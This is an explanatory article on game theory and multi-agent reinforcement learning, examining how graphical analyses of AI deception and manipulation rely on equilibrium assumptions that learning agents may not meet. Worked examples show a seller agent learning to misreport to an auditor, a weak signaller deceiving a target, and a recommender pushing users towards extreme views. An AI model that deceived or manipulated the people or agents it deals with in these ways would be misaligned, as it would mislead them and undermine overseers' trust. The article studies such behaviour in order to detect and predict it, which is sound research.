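# Equilibrium Assumptions and What Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners Actually Do

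## Games, equilibria and agents that learn

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Both apply when several AI agents act in one environment, such as trading programs in a market, robots in a warehouse, or a system whose reports another system judges. Some AI safety researchers draw such situations as graphs, called multi-agent influence diagrams, and use them to predict when an agent would gain by deceiving or manipulating another. Most of these predictions assume that the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Agents that learn from reward do not always reach an equilibrium, and when a game has several, they may reach one that the analyst did not have in mind.

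### Games and equilibria

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, define a game as a model of several decision-makers who each choose actions to further their own objectives while taking the others' choices into account. To specify a game, an analyst lists the agents, the actions available to each, and a utility function for each agent, which assigns every outcome a number based on how good it is for that agent.

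An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in every situation where the agent may have to act. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". A policy is pure if all these probabilities are 0 or 1; otherwise the agent randomises. A policy profile consists of one policy for each agent. The profile determines the probability of each outcome, and an agent's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

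A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest expected utility available against particular policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Uᵢ for agent i's expected utility. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

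Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

We can test whether a profile is an equilibrium by computing each agent's best response while holding the other agents' policies fixed, and checking that it earns no more than the agent's policy in the profile. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives some standard examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. A coordination game that pays both agents 10 if they pick the same one of two actions has three equilibria: both pick the first action, both pick the second, or each tosses a fair coin, which halves their expected utility to 5. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite simultaneous-move game like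 these has at least one equilibrium, provided that the agents may randomise.

Many games have equilibria that look implausible, and theorists have tightened the definition to exclude them. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game. This excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out, such as attacking an opponent who is certain to retaliate ruinously. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of slightly altered games, in which every agent must take every action with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero.

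### The seller and the auditor

A small invented game illustrates these definitions with numbers. A seller sends an auditor either an honest or a false report about its goods. The auditor cannot tell which it is by reading it, and either trusts the report or pays to check it. Each cell below gives the seller's utility first and the auditor's second.

| | Auditor trusts | Auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
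| Seller reports honestly | 0, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Seller misreports | +1, −2 | −1, 0 |

No pair of pure policies is stable here. If the seller always misreports, the auditor should always check, and the seller should then be honest. But checking a seller who is always honest wastes money, so the auditor should never check, and the seller should then misreport again.

Suppose the seller misreports with probability p and the auditor checks with probability q. Honesty earns the seller 0, and misreporting earns it (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. If q is below 0.5, the seller's best response is always to misreport, but the auditor's best response to that is q = 1. If q is above 0.5, the seller's best response is always to be honest, but the auditor's best response to that is q = 0. Neither case is an equilibrium, so q must be 0.5.

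The auditor will randomise only if its two actions give it the same expected utility. Trusting gives −2p and checking gives −0.5(1 − p), and these are equal when 2.5p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which the seller misreports 20% of the time and the auditor checks 50% of the time. At this equilibrium, the seller's expected utility is 0 and the auditor's is −0.4.

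This answer has two odd features. First, the 20% depends only on the auditor's utilities. If the seller's penalty for a detected lie goes from −1 to −3, the equilibrium rate of misreporting stays at 20%, while the rate of checking drops to 25%. A regulator who trusts the equilibrium would conclude that heavier fines reduce the need for audits but do not make sellers more honest. Second, the seller has no positive reason to misreport 20% of the time. Against an auditor who checks half the reports, every policy earns the seller exactly 0, including constant lying. Only the 20% rate keeps the auditor willing to check half the time, but the seller gains nothing from that.

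### How to read a multi-agent influence diagram

A table like the one above becomes unwieldy once a game has several stages, hidden facts and more than two agents. Koller and Milch devised multi-agent influence diagrams as a more compact representation, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended them to questions of cause and effect. In these diagrams, a circle is a chance event, a square is a decision and a diamond is an agent's utility. Colours show which agent each decision or utility belongs to. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows that its value depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. A missing arrow means that there is no such direct dependence or observation.

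Hammond and colleagues give the example of a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer a job. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The worker values the job at 5, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The diagram has an arrow from temperament to the worker's decision, because the worker knows their own temperament, and an arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's, because the firm sees whether the worker has a degree. It has no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision, because the firm can't see temperament, so a degree can signal the worker's temperament or mislead the firm about it.

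An analyst can use a test called d-separation to work out from the arrows alone which facts carry information about which others. The analyst traces every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks whether what an observer already knows blocks each path. In a chain (A → B → C), knowing B blocks the path because A then adds no information about C. Knowing B also blocks the path in a fork (A ← B → C), where A and C vary together only because B causes both. In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked until the observer learns B or something that B influences. If every path is blocked, the two nodes are d-separated and, given what the observer knows, statistically independent.

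In the job market, the worker's degree separates temperament from the hiring decision. An observer who knows that the worker went to university learns nothing more about temperament from the firm's offer. The firm's utility, however, is a collider. Suppose an observer knows only that the firm made a loss. The firm must have hired a lazy worker or rejected a hard-working one, so if the observer then learns that the firm hired the worker, they can conclude that the worker is lazy.

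If two nodes in the diagram are separated, they are independent whatever the probabilities in the diagram and whatever policies the agents play. This is useful to anyone who doubts that agents reach equilibrium, because they can infer independence from the arrows alone without assuming anything about the agents' policies. An open path, however, means only that some choice of probabilities would make the two nodes dependent.

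The diagram of the seller and auditor game has two squares and two diamonds, with an arrow from each square to each diamond and none between the squares, since neither agent sees the other's choice. The figure of 20% does not appear in the diagram. To calculate it, an analyst has to specify the utilities and add an assumption about how the agents choose their policies, which Hammond and colleagues write down separately as "rationality relations". Even with these additions, some diagrams have no equilibrium if the agents must randomise independently at each decision, though Hammond and colleagues prove that one always exists if no agent forgets what it has seen and done.

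### How agents learn from reward

A trained agent learns its policy from rewards instead of solving for it with algebra, as we did above. In the usual training loop, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, each agent picks an action, the combined actions change the state of the environment, and each agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that serves as utility. The loop repeats until the task ends. One complete run is called an episode, which for the seller and auditor is a single report and a single response. Training usually begins with random policies and runs for many episodes, during which each agent's learning algorithm adjusts its policy towards actions that have earned more reward.

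*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) distinguishes value-based algorithms, which estimate the expected reward and act on the estimates, from policy-based algorithms, which change the policy directly.

Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. For each state s and action a it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After earning reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the estimate:

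Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)].

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. Since the seller's episodes end after one report, the term with γ drops out and the rule becomes a running average. With α at 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, a lie that the auditor trusts raises the estimated value of lying to 0.1, and a second lie that the auditor catches lowers it to −0.01. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate plays a pure policy, so it cannot misreport 20% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues warn that such algorithms cannot learn equilibria that require randomising.

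Policy gradient methods do not have that limitation. The policy depends on adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm shifts them in the direction that seems to raise expected reward. Suppose the seller's only parameter is p, its probability of misreporting. Its expected utility is p(1 − 2q), with slope 1 − 2q, so the seller raises p whenever the auditor checks less than half the time. The auditor's slope is 2.5p − 0.5, so the auditor raises q whenever the seller misreports more than 20% of the time. Both slopes are zero only at the equilibrium, so agents that are already there have no reason to move, but this does not show that agents starting elsewhere will reach it.

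Multiplicative weights is older and simpler, and much of the theory of learning in games concerns it. The agent keeps one weight per action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with what that action would have earned, commonly e raised to the payoff times a small step size. Suppose the seller starts with both weights at 1 and a step size of 0.1, and the auditor trusts the first report. The weight on lying rises to about 1.105, the weight on honesty stays at 1, and the seller now lies with probability 0.525. Unlike in Q-learning, the agent needs to know what the untried actions would have paid.

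A learner that has to try an action to find out its payoff must also explore, sometimes taking actions that do not look best. Otherwise one unlucky early lie could put the seller off lying for good, even if the auditor later became lax. Exploration helps make learning reliable for a single agent in an unchanging environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) note in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that Q-learning provably finds the optimal values in that setting, given suitable conditions on how it selects actions and changes its learning rate. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that the usual condition on the rate is that it should fall slowly enough to overcome a bad start and fast enough for the estimates to settle.

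Most results about several learners concern self-play, which Shoham and colleagues define as all the agents using the same learning procedure. In work on game-playing systems, the term often refers more narrowly to training one policy against copies of itself.

### The moving target

The guarantee for Q-learning requires an environment that stays the same, and another learner breaks that condition. Suppose the auditor checks 30% of reports. Lying then earns the seller 0.4 on average, so the seller learns to lie. The auditor then learns to check 70%, and lying now earns −0.4 on average, although the seller's policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the environment stay the same, only because other agents have updated their policies. What the seller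 learned from the lenient auditor is now out of date, and when the seller adapts, what the auditor learned becomes out of date too. Albrecht and colleagues call this the moving target problem and say it can make learning cyclic and unstable.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, emphasises that the target moves because the other agents are learning. A learner can average out random noise, but this change is structured, and in the seller's case it runs directly against whatever the seller has just found profitable. Shoham and colleagues accept that an agent may treat the others as part of the environment so long as their behaviour is stationary, but warn that this approach can fail once an opponent adapts to the history of play. An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reports that agents which ignore one another in this way may fail to converge outside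 a few special settings, yet often perform acceptably in practice. Acceptable performance is not enough to forecast how often a seller lies, which requires something closer to convergence.

Shoham and colleagues were already uneasy about such forecasts. Their example is a 2005 rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants. The equilibrium policy, randomising evenly, would not have won, and the champion said he read his competitors' minds. Shoham and colleagues did expect two players, especially computer programs, to drift towards equilibrium if they played so simple a game for long enough, but they offered this only as a belief. They also repeated the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that game theory is unusual in having a notion of equilibrium without a process that brings it about.

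The seller and auditor game is about as simple as rock-paper-scissors, and its equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra, but neither agent does that algebra. Each one adjusts to its own rewards while its opponent does the same. At the equilibrium, the seller would lose nothing by lying every time, so an analyst needs a reason to expect 20% from two trained agents.

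## Where graphical analyses of deception assume equilibrium

An analyst with a diagram of a game can ask three questions about deception. Given the agents' existing policies, is one agent deceiving another? Will agents that have not yet trained learn to deceive? How will agents respond if a designer changes the game, for example by raising the fine for lying? The answer to the first question does not depend on how the agents acquired their policies. To answer the other two, the analyst has to assume something about how agents choose policies, usually that they play an equilibrium.

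Researchers often pose these questions in a structural causal game, a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causes. Each chance event and each utility in the game follows a deterministic equation with random inputs, so the random inputs and the agents' policies together determine everything that happens. An analyst can therefore rerun the same episode with one thing changed and see what would have happened instead.

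### Judging policies that already exist

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its own type and either defends or retreats. A target sees this action but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

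Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only signallers that retreat. The signaller then earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 2.9 on average. If it honestly retreated when weak, the target would attack, and its average would fall to 2.8. When the target sees a defence, there is still a 90% chance that the signaller is strong, so the target does best not to attack. Neither agent can gain by changing its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

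To decide whether the weak signaller is deceiving the target, Sahbane and colleagues use definitions from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. These definitions build on a philosophical account of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Since nobody can read beliefs and intentions directly off a policy, the definitions replace each with a test of behaviour.

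An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If it had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

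An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. To test this, the analyst guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent would then accept the alternative. Here the outcome is that the target does not attack, and the alternative is the honest policy. If the target never attacks, the signaller earns 3 by being honest and 2.9 by always defending. The signaller would switch to honesty, so it defends when weak to prevent an attack.

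The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about the proposition, and the signaller does not itself believe the proposition. All three conditions hold whenever the weak signaller defends.

The conditions can also hold outside equilibrium. Suppose training stops early, when the signaller defends in only half of the cases where it is weak. It earns 2.85 on average and could earn more by defending more often, so the agents are not in equilibrium. Against a target that never attacks, it would earn 2.95, still less than the 3 for honesty, so it passes the test for intention. In each episode where it is weak and defends, it deceives the target. Sahbane and colleagues' checking algorithm does not require equilibrium either, although they ran it with the target held at its equilibrium policy. It takes any policy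 profile and a reference policy, goes through every setting of the random inputs, and reports deception if the conditions hold in at least one.

The test for belief depends on how the target would act if it could see whether the signaller was strong or weak. A policy profile leaves this out, because the target only ever sees a defence or a retreat. In a game this small, we can assume that the target would choose the better action. For a large trained model, someone would have to retrain the target with the signaller's type visible, or else assume that it would respond sensibly. Either way, the assumption concerns one agent with extra information, which is much weaker than assuming that all the agents have reached equilibrium together.

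The test for belief also gives an odd result for a signaller that defends whatever its type. Because this signaller would act the same on observing strength or weakness, the definition, taken literally, implies that it has no belief about its own type, even though it observes that type. The condition that the deceiver should not believe the falsehood, which is supposed to separate liars from agents that are sincerely mistaken, then holds automatically. It therefore cannot separate them when an agent's behaviour does not depend on the fact in question.

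### From a game to a prediction

To predict that the signaller will always defend, the analyst needs an account of where policies come from. Hammond and colleagues put this account into the diagram by giving every node an additional parent, a mechanism variable, which determines how the node behaves. For a chance event or a utility, the mechanism variable holds the parameters, such as the 0.9 probability that the signaller is strong. For a decision, it holds the agent's decision rule, the part of its policy that applies to that decision. Arrows between mechanism variables show what each decision rule depends on. These arrows can form loops, since the signaller's best rule depends on the target's and vice versa.

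A rationality relation specifies which decision rules an agent may choose, given the game and the other decision rules. It can allow several because agents are sometimes indifferent. When the auditor in the earlier example checks half of all reports, the seller earns the same at every rate of lying, so a relation based on best responses allows every rate. A policy profile is a rational outcome if it satisfies every agent's relation. When each agent makes one decision and the relations allow only best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Stricter relations yield the subgame perfect or trembling-hand perfect equilibria.

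Hammond and colleagues remark that the relations can also represent bounded rationality, for instance by allowing any rule whose utility is within a small amount ε of the best available. They also mention agents that always randomise, or that minimise their own utility. Predictions from these looser relations are weaker. If the auditor checks half the time and ε is 0.1, the seller's rate of lying could be anything from 12% to 28%, whereas in exact equilibrium it is 20%.

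However loose the relations are, a rational outcome is a profile in which all the rules are compatible at the same time. This is a poor description of two learners whose policies keep cycling in response to each other. An analyst could define relations that allow exactly the profiles in the cycle, but would first have to find the cycle by some other means. The framework also assumes that every agent knows the parameters of the game, whereas a reinforcement learner starts without that knowledge and learns what it can from its rewards.

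Because a game can have several rational outcomes, Hammond and colleagues answer a query with a set of values, one for each outcome. The analyst can then report the highest and lowest values, check whether a statement holds in every outcome or only some, or assign probabilities to the outcomes.

The signaller's game shows why the set matters. It has another kind of equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only signallers that defend. A strong signaller then earns 2 by retreating instead of 1 by defending, and a weak one earns 3 instead of 0. The target does best to spare a signaller that retreats, because 90% of signallers are strong. The target loses nothing by planning to attack signallers that defend, because none do, even though it seems perverse to treat a defence as a sign of weakness. The set of equilibrium probabilities that a weak signaller defends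 is therefore {0, 1}. The prediction that weak signallers imitate strong ones depends on whether the agents play an equilibrium and on which one they play.

### Which decision rules depend on which

Without solving a game, an analyst can use its graph to find which parts of the game could affect an agent's choice. Koller and Milch defined strategic relevance for this purpose. Decision rule A is strategically relevant to decision rule B if changing A can make an optimal choice of B suboptimal.

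The graphical test uses d-separation to determine whether the signaller's rule is relevant to the target's. We attach a node for the signaller's rule to its decision, then check whether that node is d-connected to the target's utility, given the target's decision and everything the target observes. The target observes the signaller's action, which is a collider between the signaller's rule and its type. Conditioning on this action opens a path from the rule through the type to the target's utility, so the rule is relevant. For example, the target can infer strength from a defence if the signaller defends only when strong, but not if it always defends.

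If the target could also see the type, the path would be blocked. The signaller's rule would no longer be strategically relevant, because the target would already know everything that affects its payoff.

Hammond and colleagues extend relevance to the parameters of the game and to other rationality relations. Best-response relevance, the version for Nash equilibrium, is broader than strategic relevance. A mechanism is relevant in this sense if it passes the test above or affects what the agent observes. Observations matter here because a best response only has to do well on average. Suppose again that the target sees the signaller's type. If the signaller never retreats, the target can adopt any rule for retreating signallers and still play a best response. If the signaller sometimes retreats, some of those rules are no longer best responses. The signaller's rule is therefore relevant to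 the target in the best-response sense but not in the strategic sense, which requires a sensible action in every situation the target might face.

A learning target that never meets retreating signallers receives no rewards for how it treats them, so training does not steer it toward any particular rule for treating them. Yet the equilibrium in which everyone defends depends on that rule, because a weak signaller prefers defending only if the target would attack at least half of those that retreat.

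Relevance also shows that a change can affect an agent indirectly. The seller's fine is relevant to the seller's decision rule, but not to the auditor's once the seller's rule is given, because the fine does not enter the auditor's utility. Yet at equilibrium, a heavier fine reduces checking and leaves lying unchanged. The fine affects the auditor through the seller's rule, even though that rule ends up unchanged. If this happened over time, the seller would first lie less, the auditor would then check less, and the seller would gradually return to its old rate of lying. The equilibrium calculation gives only the endpoint, which the agents would still have to reach by learning.

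### Reasons to influence another agent

Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal's *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (2007) uses influence diagrams to classify the reasons an agent can have for caring about a decision. Hammond and colleagues cite these reasoning patterns among the concepts that causal games can express.

The simplest pattern is a direct effect, where the decision changes the agent's own utility without passing through anyone else's choice, as with the signaller's bonus for taking the action that suits its type. The other patterns work through another agent's response. In signalling, an agent's action conveys something it knows and the other does not, as when the signaller defends. In manipulation, an agent changes something the other cares about and can see, so that the other's best choice changes. A seller could do this by openly making its records harder to check. In revealing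 or denying, an agent controls whether another finds something out, as when a seller decides whether to pass on a laboratory report it has not read.

Each of the indirect patterns needs a path through the diagram. The arrows show whether that path exists, but not whether the agent has any reason to use it. If the target never attacks, the path from the signaller's action to the target's decision still exists, but the signaller gains nothing by sending a false signal. The signaller's incentive therefore depends on how the target responds, and an analyst who assumes equilibrium is assuming that response.

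Assumptions about how other agents respond can determine whether information helps or harms an agent. For a single decision-maker, knowing more before choosing never lowers expected utility, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Hammond and colleagues note that this fails with several agents if the others are aware of what one of them has learned. The others may change their policies in response, so the agent can be better off not knowing.

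### Changes that agents can and cannot adapt to

Hammond and colleagues classify changes to a game, or interventions, by whether the agents know about them when they choose their policies. Pre-policy interventions happen before the agents choose, so the analyst works out new rational outcomes. Post-policy interventions happen afterwards, so the agents keep their old policies even if those no longer make sense. An intervention can therefore be post-policy even if it affects the first move of the game.

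Suppose the seller and the auditor are at equilibrium, and someone then forces the auditor to check every report. The effect on the seller's honesty depends on whether the seller knows about this before it chooses its policy. If it doesn't know, it still lies 20% of the time and is caught every time, which gives it an expected utility of −0.2 and the auditor −0.4. If it knows, it is always honest. The seller then gets 0 and the auditor gets −0.5, because each check reduces the auditor's utility and none finds a lie.

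We could calculate the effect of secret checking from the policies in use alone. These were equilibrium policies, but the same calculation would work for a seller that lies 37% of the time. For announced checking, we had to assume that the seller would find its best response. That assumption is mild here because the auditor always checks, so the seller is learning against a fixed policy. It is much stronger when both agents can adapt, as they can after the fine changes.

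Hammond and colleagues' largest worked example models a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The model has two insurers, one with 60% of the customers. Switching costs £38 for the 72% of customers who are "savvy", and the rest never switch. Each policy costs £206 to supply. The ban is a pre-policy intervention, because insurers know about it before they set prices.

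Hammond and colleagues assume pure trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and calculate that insurers charge existing customers £244 and new ones £206 before the ban. After it, one insurer charges everybody £288 and the other £250. They report four possible shares of customers switching before the ban (0%, 28.8%, 43.2% and 72%) and two after it (0% and 43.2%). Weighting these outcomes equally, they conclude that the ban reduces average switching from 36% to 21.6%.

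These figures depend on what customers do when they are indifferent between staying and leaving. Before the ban, a savvy customer pays £244 to stay, or £206 plus £38 to leave, so the two options are tied. But if savvy customers did leave at that price, their insurer could charge £243 and keep them all. It would then earn £37 on every existing customer instead of £38 on the 28% who never switch. Since the model sets prices in whole pounds, the outcomes with switching do not seem to be equilibria. The prices after the ban also leave some customers indifferent, and whichever way they go, one of the insurers would gain by cutting its price by £1. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified and the equilibrium assumption not truly realistic. The example is a useful demonstration of the method, but the estimate of 14.4 percentage points should carry little weight. Even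 if all the outcomes had been equilibria, weighting them equally would have given no evidence about which one the insurers would reach.

Counterfactual questions also require us to choose how much of what we have learned about the agents' equilibrium to carry over to the altered game. Suppose we have watched a signaller deceive a target, and we ask what it would have done if both agents had known from the start that attacks would carry a larger penalty. Our observations tell us something about which equilibrium the agents were playing. Hammond and colleagues mostly use what they call the simplicity principle, which discards this information and recomputes all the decision rules. They also describe a closest-possible-world principle, which keeps any rule that the change could not have affected. Neither principle describes an agent that continues training from its current policy after the game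 changes. Such an agent can carry old behaviour into the new game even where the change affects its incentives.

### Finding the agents by experiment

So far the analyst has decided which parts of a system are agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to find out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on an icy track that can run left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by running right and 30% by running left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start running left. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would stop adapting to the cheese's location. This pattern of responses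 identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into algorithms that recover the diagram of a game from interventions, and prove the algorithms correct under five assumptions. Two of these concern how agents choose. Assumption 2 is that after any intervention on the mechanisms, the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium, with a best response in every situation. Assumption 3 is that each agent ranks its decision rules in a fixed order and, when several are equally good, always picks the highest-ranked one. Without this assumption, an agent might switch between equally good rules for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake the switch for a response to the intervention. Kenton and colleagues also assume that the equations linking the mechanisms have exactly one solution, whereas Hammond and colleagues allow a set of solutions.

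The seller and the auditor cannot satisfy both assumptions about choice. At equilibrium the auditor is indifferent and checks 50% of reports, so by Assumption 3 checking 50% must be its highest-ranked rule. With a fine of 3, the auditor is again indifferent at equilibrium, so it should still check 50%, but the new equilibrium requires 25%. The guarantee therefore does not cover this game, or others like it in which agents must randomise at rates that depend on each other's payoffs.

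The experiments require less than the assumptions suggest. To test whether one mechanism affects another, the algorithm varies the first and fixes all the remaining mechanisms, including the other agents' decision rules. For the seller, this means training it against a frozen auditor, changing the fine, and training it again. The seller faces an unchanging environment each time, which is the setting where a single learner has the best guarantees. An experimenter could therefore recover the diagram's arrows even if the seller and the auditor would never settle when training together. The arrows would show what each agent responds to, but not what the two would do when both adapt.

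Graphical analyses can mislead even if every agent plays a perfect equilibrium, because they also rely on other assumptions. For example, a content recommender might push users towards extreme views because users with such views are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. In the ordinary diagram, the system then has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such a model to past data about users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the system's policy. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence. They conclude that analysts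 can rely on the ordinary diagram only if the mechanisms of chance events and utilities do not depend on other mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues hold that, under this definition, a policy that developers freeze after training is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They do count the training process that produced it as an agent. They treat a thermostat in the same way. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known.

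This affects what it means to accuse a trained model of deception. Sahbane and colleagues use the same notion of agency, defining belief and intention by how an agent would adapt. The frozen signaller that defends when weak would keep doing so even against a target that never attacks. To establish that it intends to prevent an attack, we have to ask whether training against such a target would have produced an honest signaller. The intention then belongs to the policy and its training process together, and the evidence for it has to come from retraining the policy or predicting what retraining would do.

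For a repeated game, Kenton and colleagues propose to measure a decision rule by observing many episodes "after any learning dynamics has converged", and to treat an intervention on a single later episode as post-policy. This works well for the mouse, because the ice and the cheese do not learn. But if the seller and the auditor are both still learning, the seller's rate of lying may never stop changing, which would leave no settled decision rule to measure.

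## Why no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report that they know of no learning rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game, from every starting point, with a manageable amount of computation at each step. Defenders of the equilibrium assumption often say that players "will eventually get there", wherever they start, which Biggar and colleagues observe turns a question about rational choice into one about learning. Researchers have proposed dozens of learning rules over seven decades, many of them in the hope of supporting that claim. Even Nash's 1950 proof that equilibria exist began with a rule for adjusting policies, and that rule can cycle.

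### Shapley's game

Fictitious play is one of the oldest learning rules. Each player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to them. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley later found a small game in which they do not converge.

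| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Centre | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random and earn 1 each on average. Suppose they start at Top and Middle. The row player gains by switching to Bottom, the column player then gains by switching to Left, and four more switches of this kind (to Centre, Right, Top and Middle) bring them back to the start. In each of the six cells on this route, the players' payoffs total 3, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. Under fictitious play, the opponent reacts to a new action only once it outweighs a history that keeps growing, so the players stay longer and longer in each cell and the frequencies of their actions never settle.

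In *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues asked whether multiplicative weights does better in this game. They studied each player's time average, its policy averaged over all rounds so far, which can converge even if the policy itself keeps changing. In their simplest setting, each player learns exactly what every action would earn on average against the opponent's current policy. If both players use the same step size but start with different policies, even the time averages fail to converge.

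The proof measures the distance between the two policies by taking the ratio of the row player's probability to the column player's for each action, then subtracting the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. This distance is zero if the policies match, and otherwise it rises with every update, without limit. If the averages approached the equilibrium, one player would eventually take some action with probability above 0.999 while the other took it with probability below 0.001. The players would then switch between nearly pure policies, with each run at least 1.8 times as long as the last, so the averages cannot converge.

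The one exception is that players with the same starting policy and the same step size, up to 0.6, reach the equilibrium exponentially fast. A developer who trained two exact copies against each other in this setting could conclude that the equilibrium was stable, even though any small difference between the copies would have grown. Daskalakis and colleagues also show that play drifts away from the equilibrium when the players see only each other's sampled actions or only their own payoffs.

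### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Two particular rules fail to reach equilibrium in Shapley's game. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a theorem about a much larger family, the "uncoupled" rules, in which the way a player updates its policy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, by Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, summarises the result as showing that deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rules that satisfy some regularity conditions do not converge to Nash equilibrium in general. Independent reinforcement learners are uncoupled because each one adjusts only to its own rewards.

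A simplified version of the argument works for the seller and the auditor. Recall that the equilibrium rate of lying, p, depends only on the auditor's payoffs. It is 0.2 in the original game, but it would be 0.5 if checking an honest report cost the auditor 2 instead of 0.5. The equilibrium rate of checking, q, is 0.5 either way. A seller with an uncoupled rule behaves the same way in both cases. If the rule is to rest at the equilibrium whatever the auditor's payoffs are, it must leave p alone whenever q is 0.5, for every value of p. By the same reasoning, the auditor's rule must leave q alone whenever p is 0.2. If the rules are smooth, then close to the equilibrium the players move approximately as follows, for some constants a and b:

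dp/dt = a(q − 0.5)

dq/dt = b(p − 0.2)

Neither equation contains a term that pulls a player back towards its own equilibrium policy. If a and b have the same sign, almost every nearby starting point leads away from the equilibrium. If they have opposite signs, as they do for the policy gradient learners described earlier (a = −2, b = 2.5), the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer. They could converge only because of smaller terms that the approximation leaves out, and the general theorem needs its regularity conditions to deal with such cases.

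The impossibility result does not apply to some rules because they break one of its conditions. Fictitious play converges in this game, as it does whenever one of two players has only two actions. Its response is not smooth, because the seller jumps from always lying to never lying as its estimate of q passes 0.5. Rules that use randomness can also fall outside the result. In regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 2006, a player keeps its policy as long as that policy performs almost as well as the best alternative, and otherwise draws a new one at random. Yongacoglu and colleagues list several convergence results for rules of this type. Players using these rules find an equilibrium by trying different policies, which can take a very long time when there are many.

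### A ring of equilibria

Some obstacles remain even when a learning rule can use the other players' payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers any continuous rule that determines the next policy profile from the current one. The rule may use everyone's payoffs and even move players against their own interests, but it may not use randomness or memory of earlier play.

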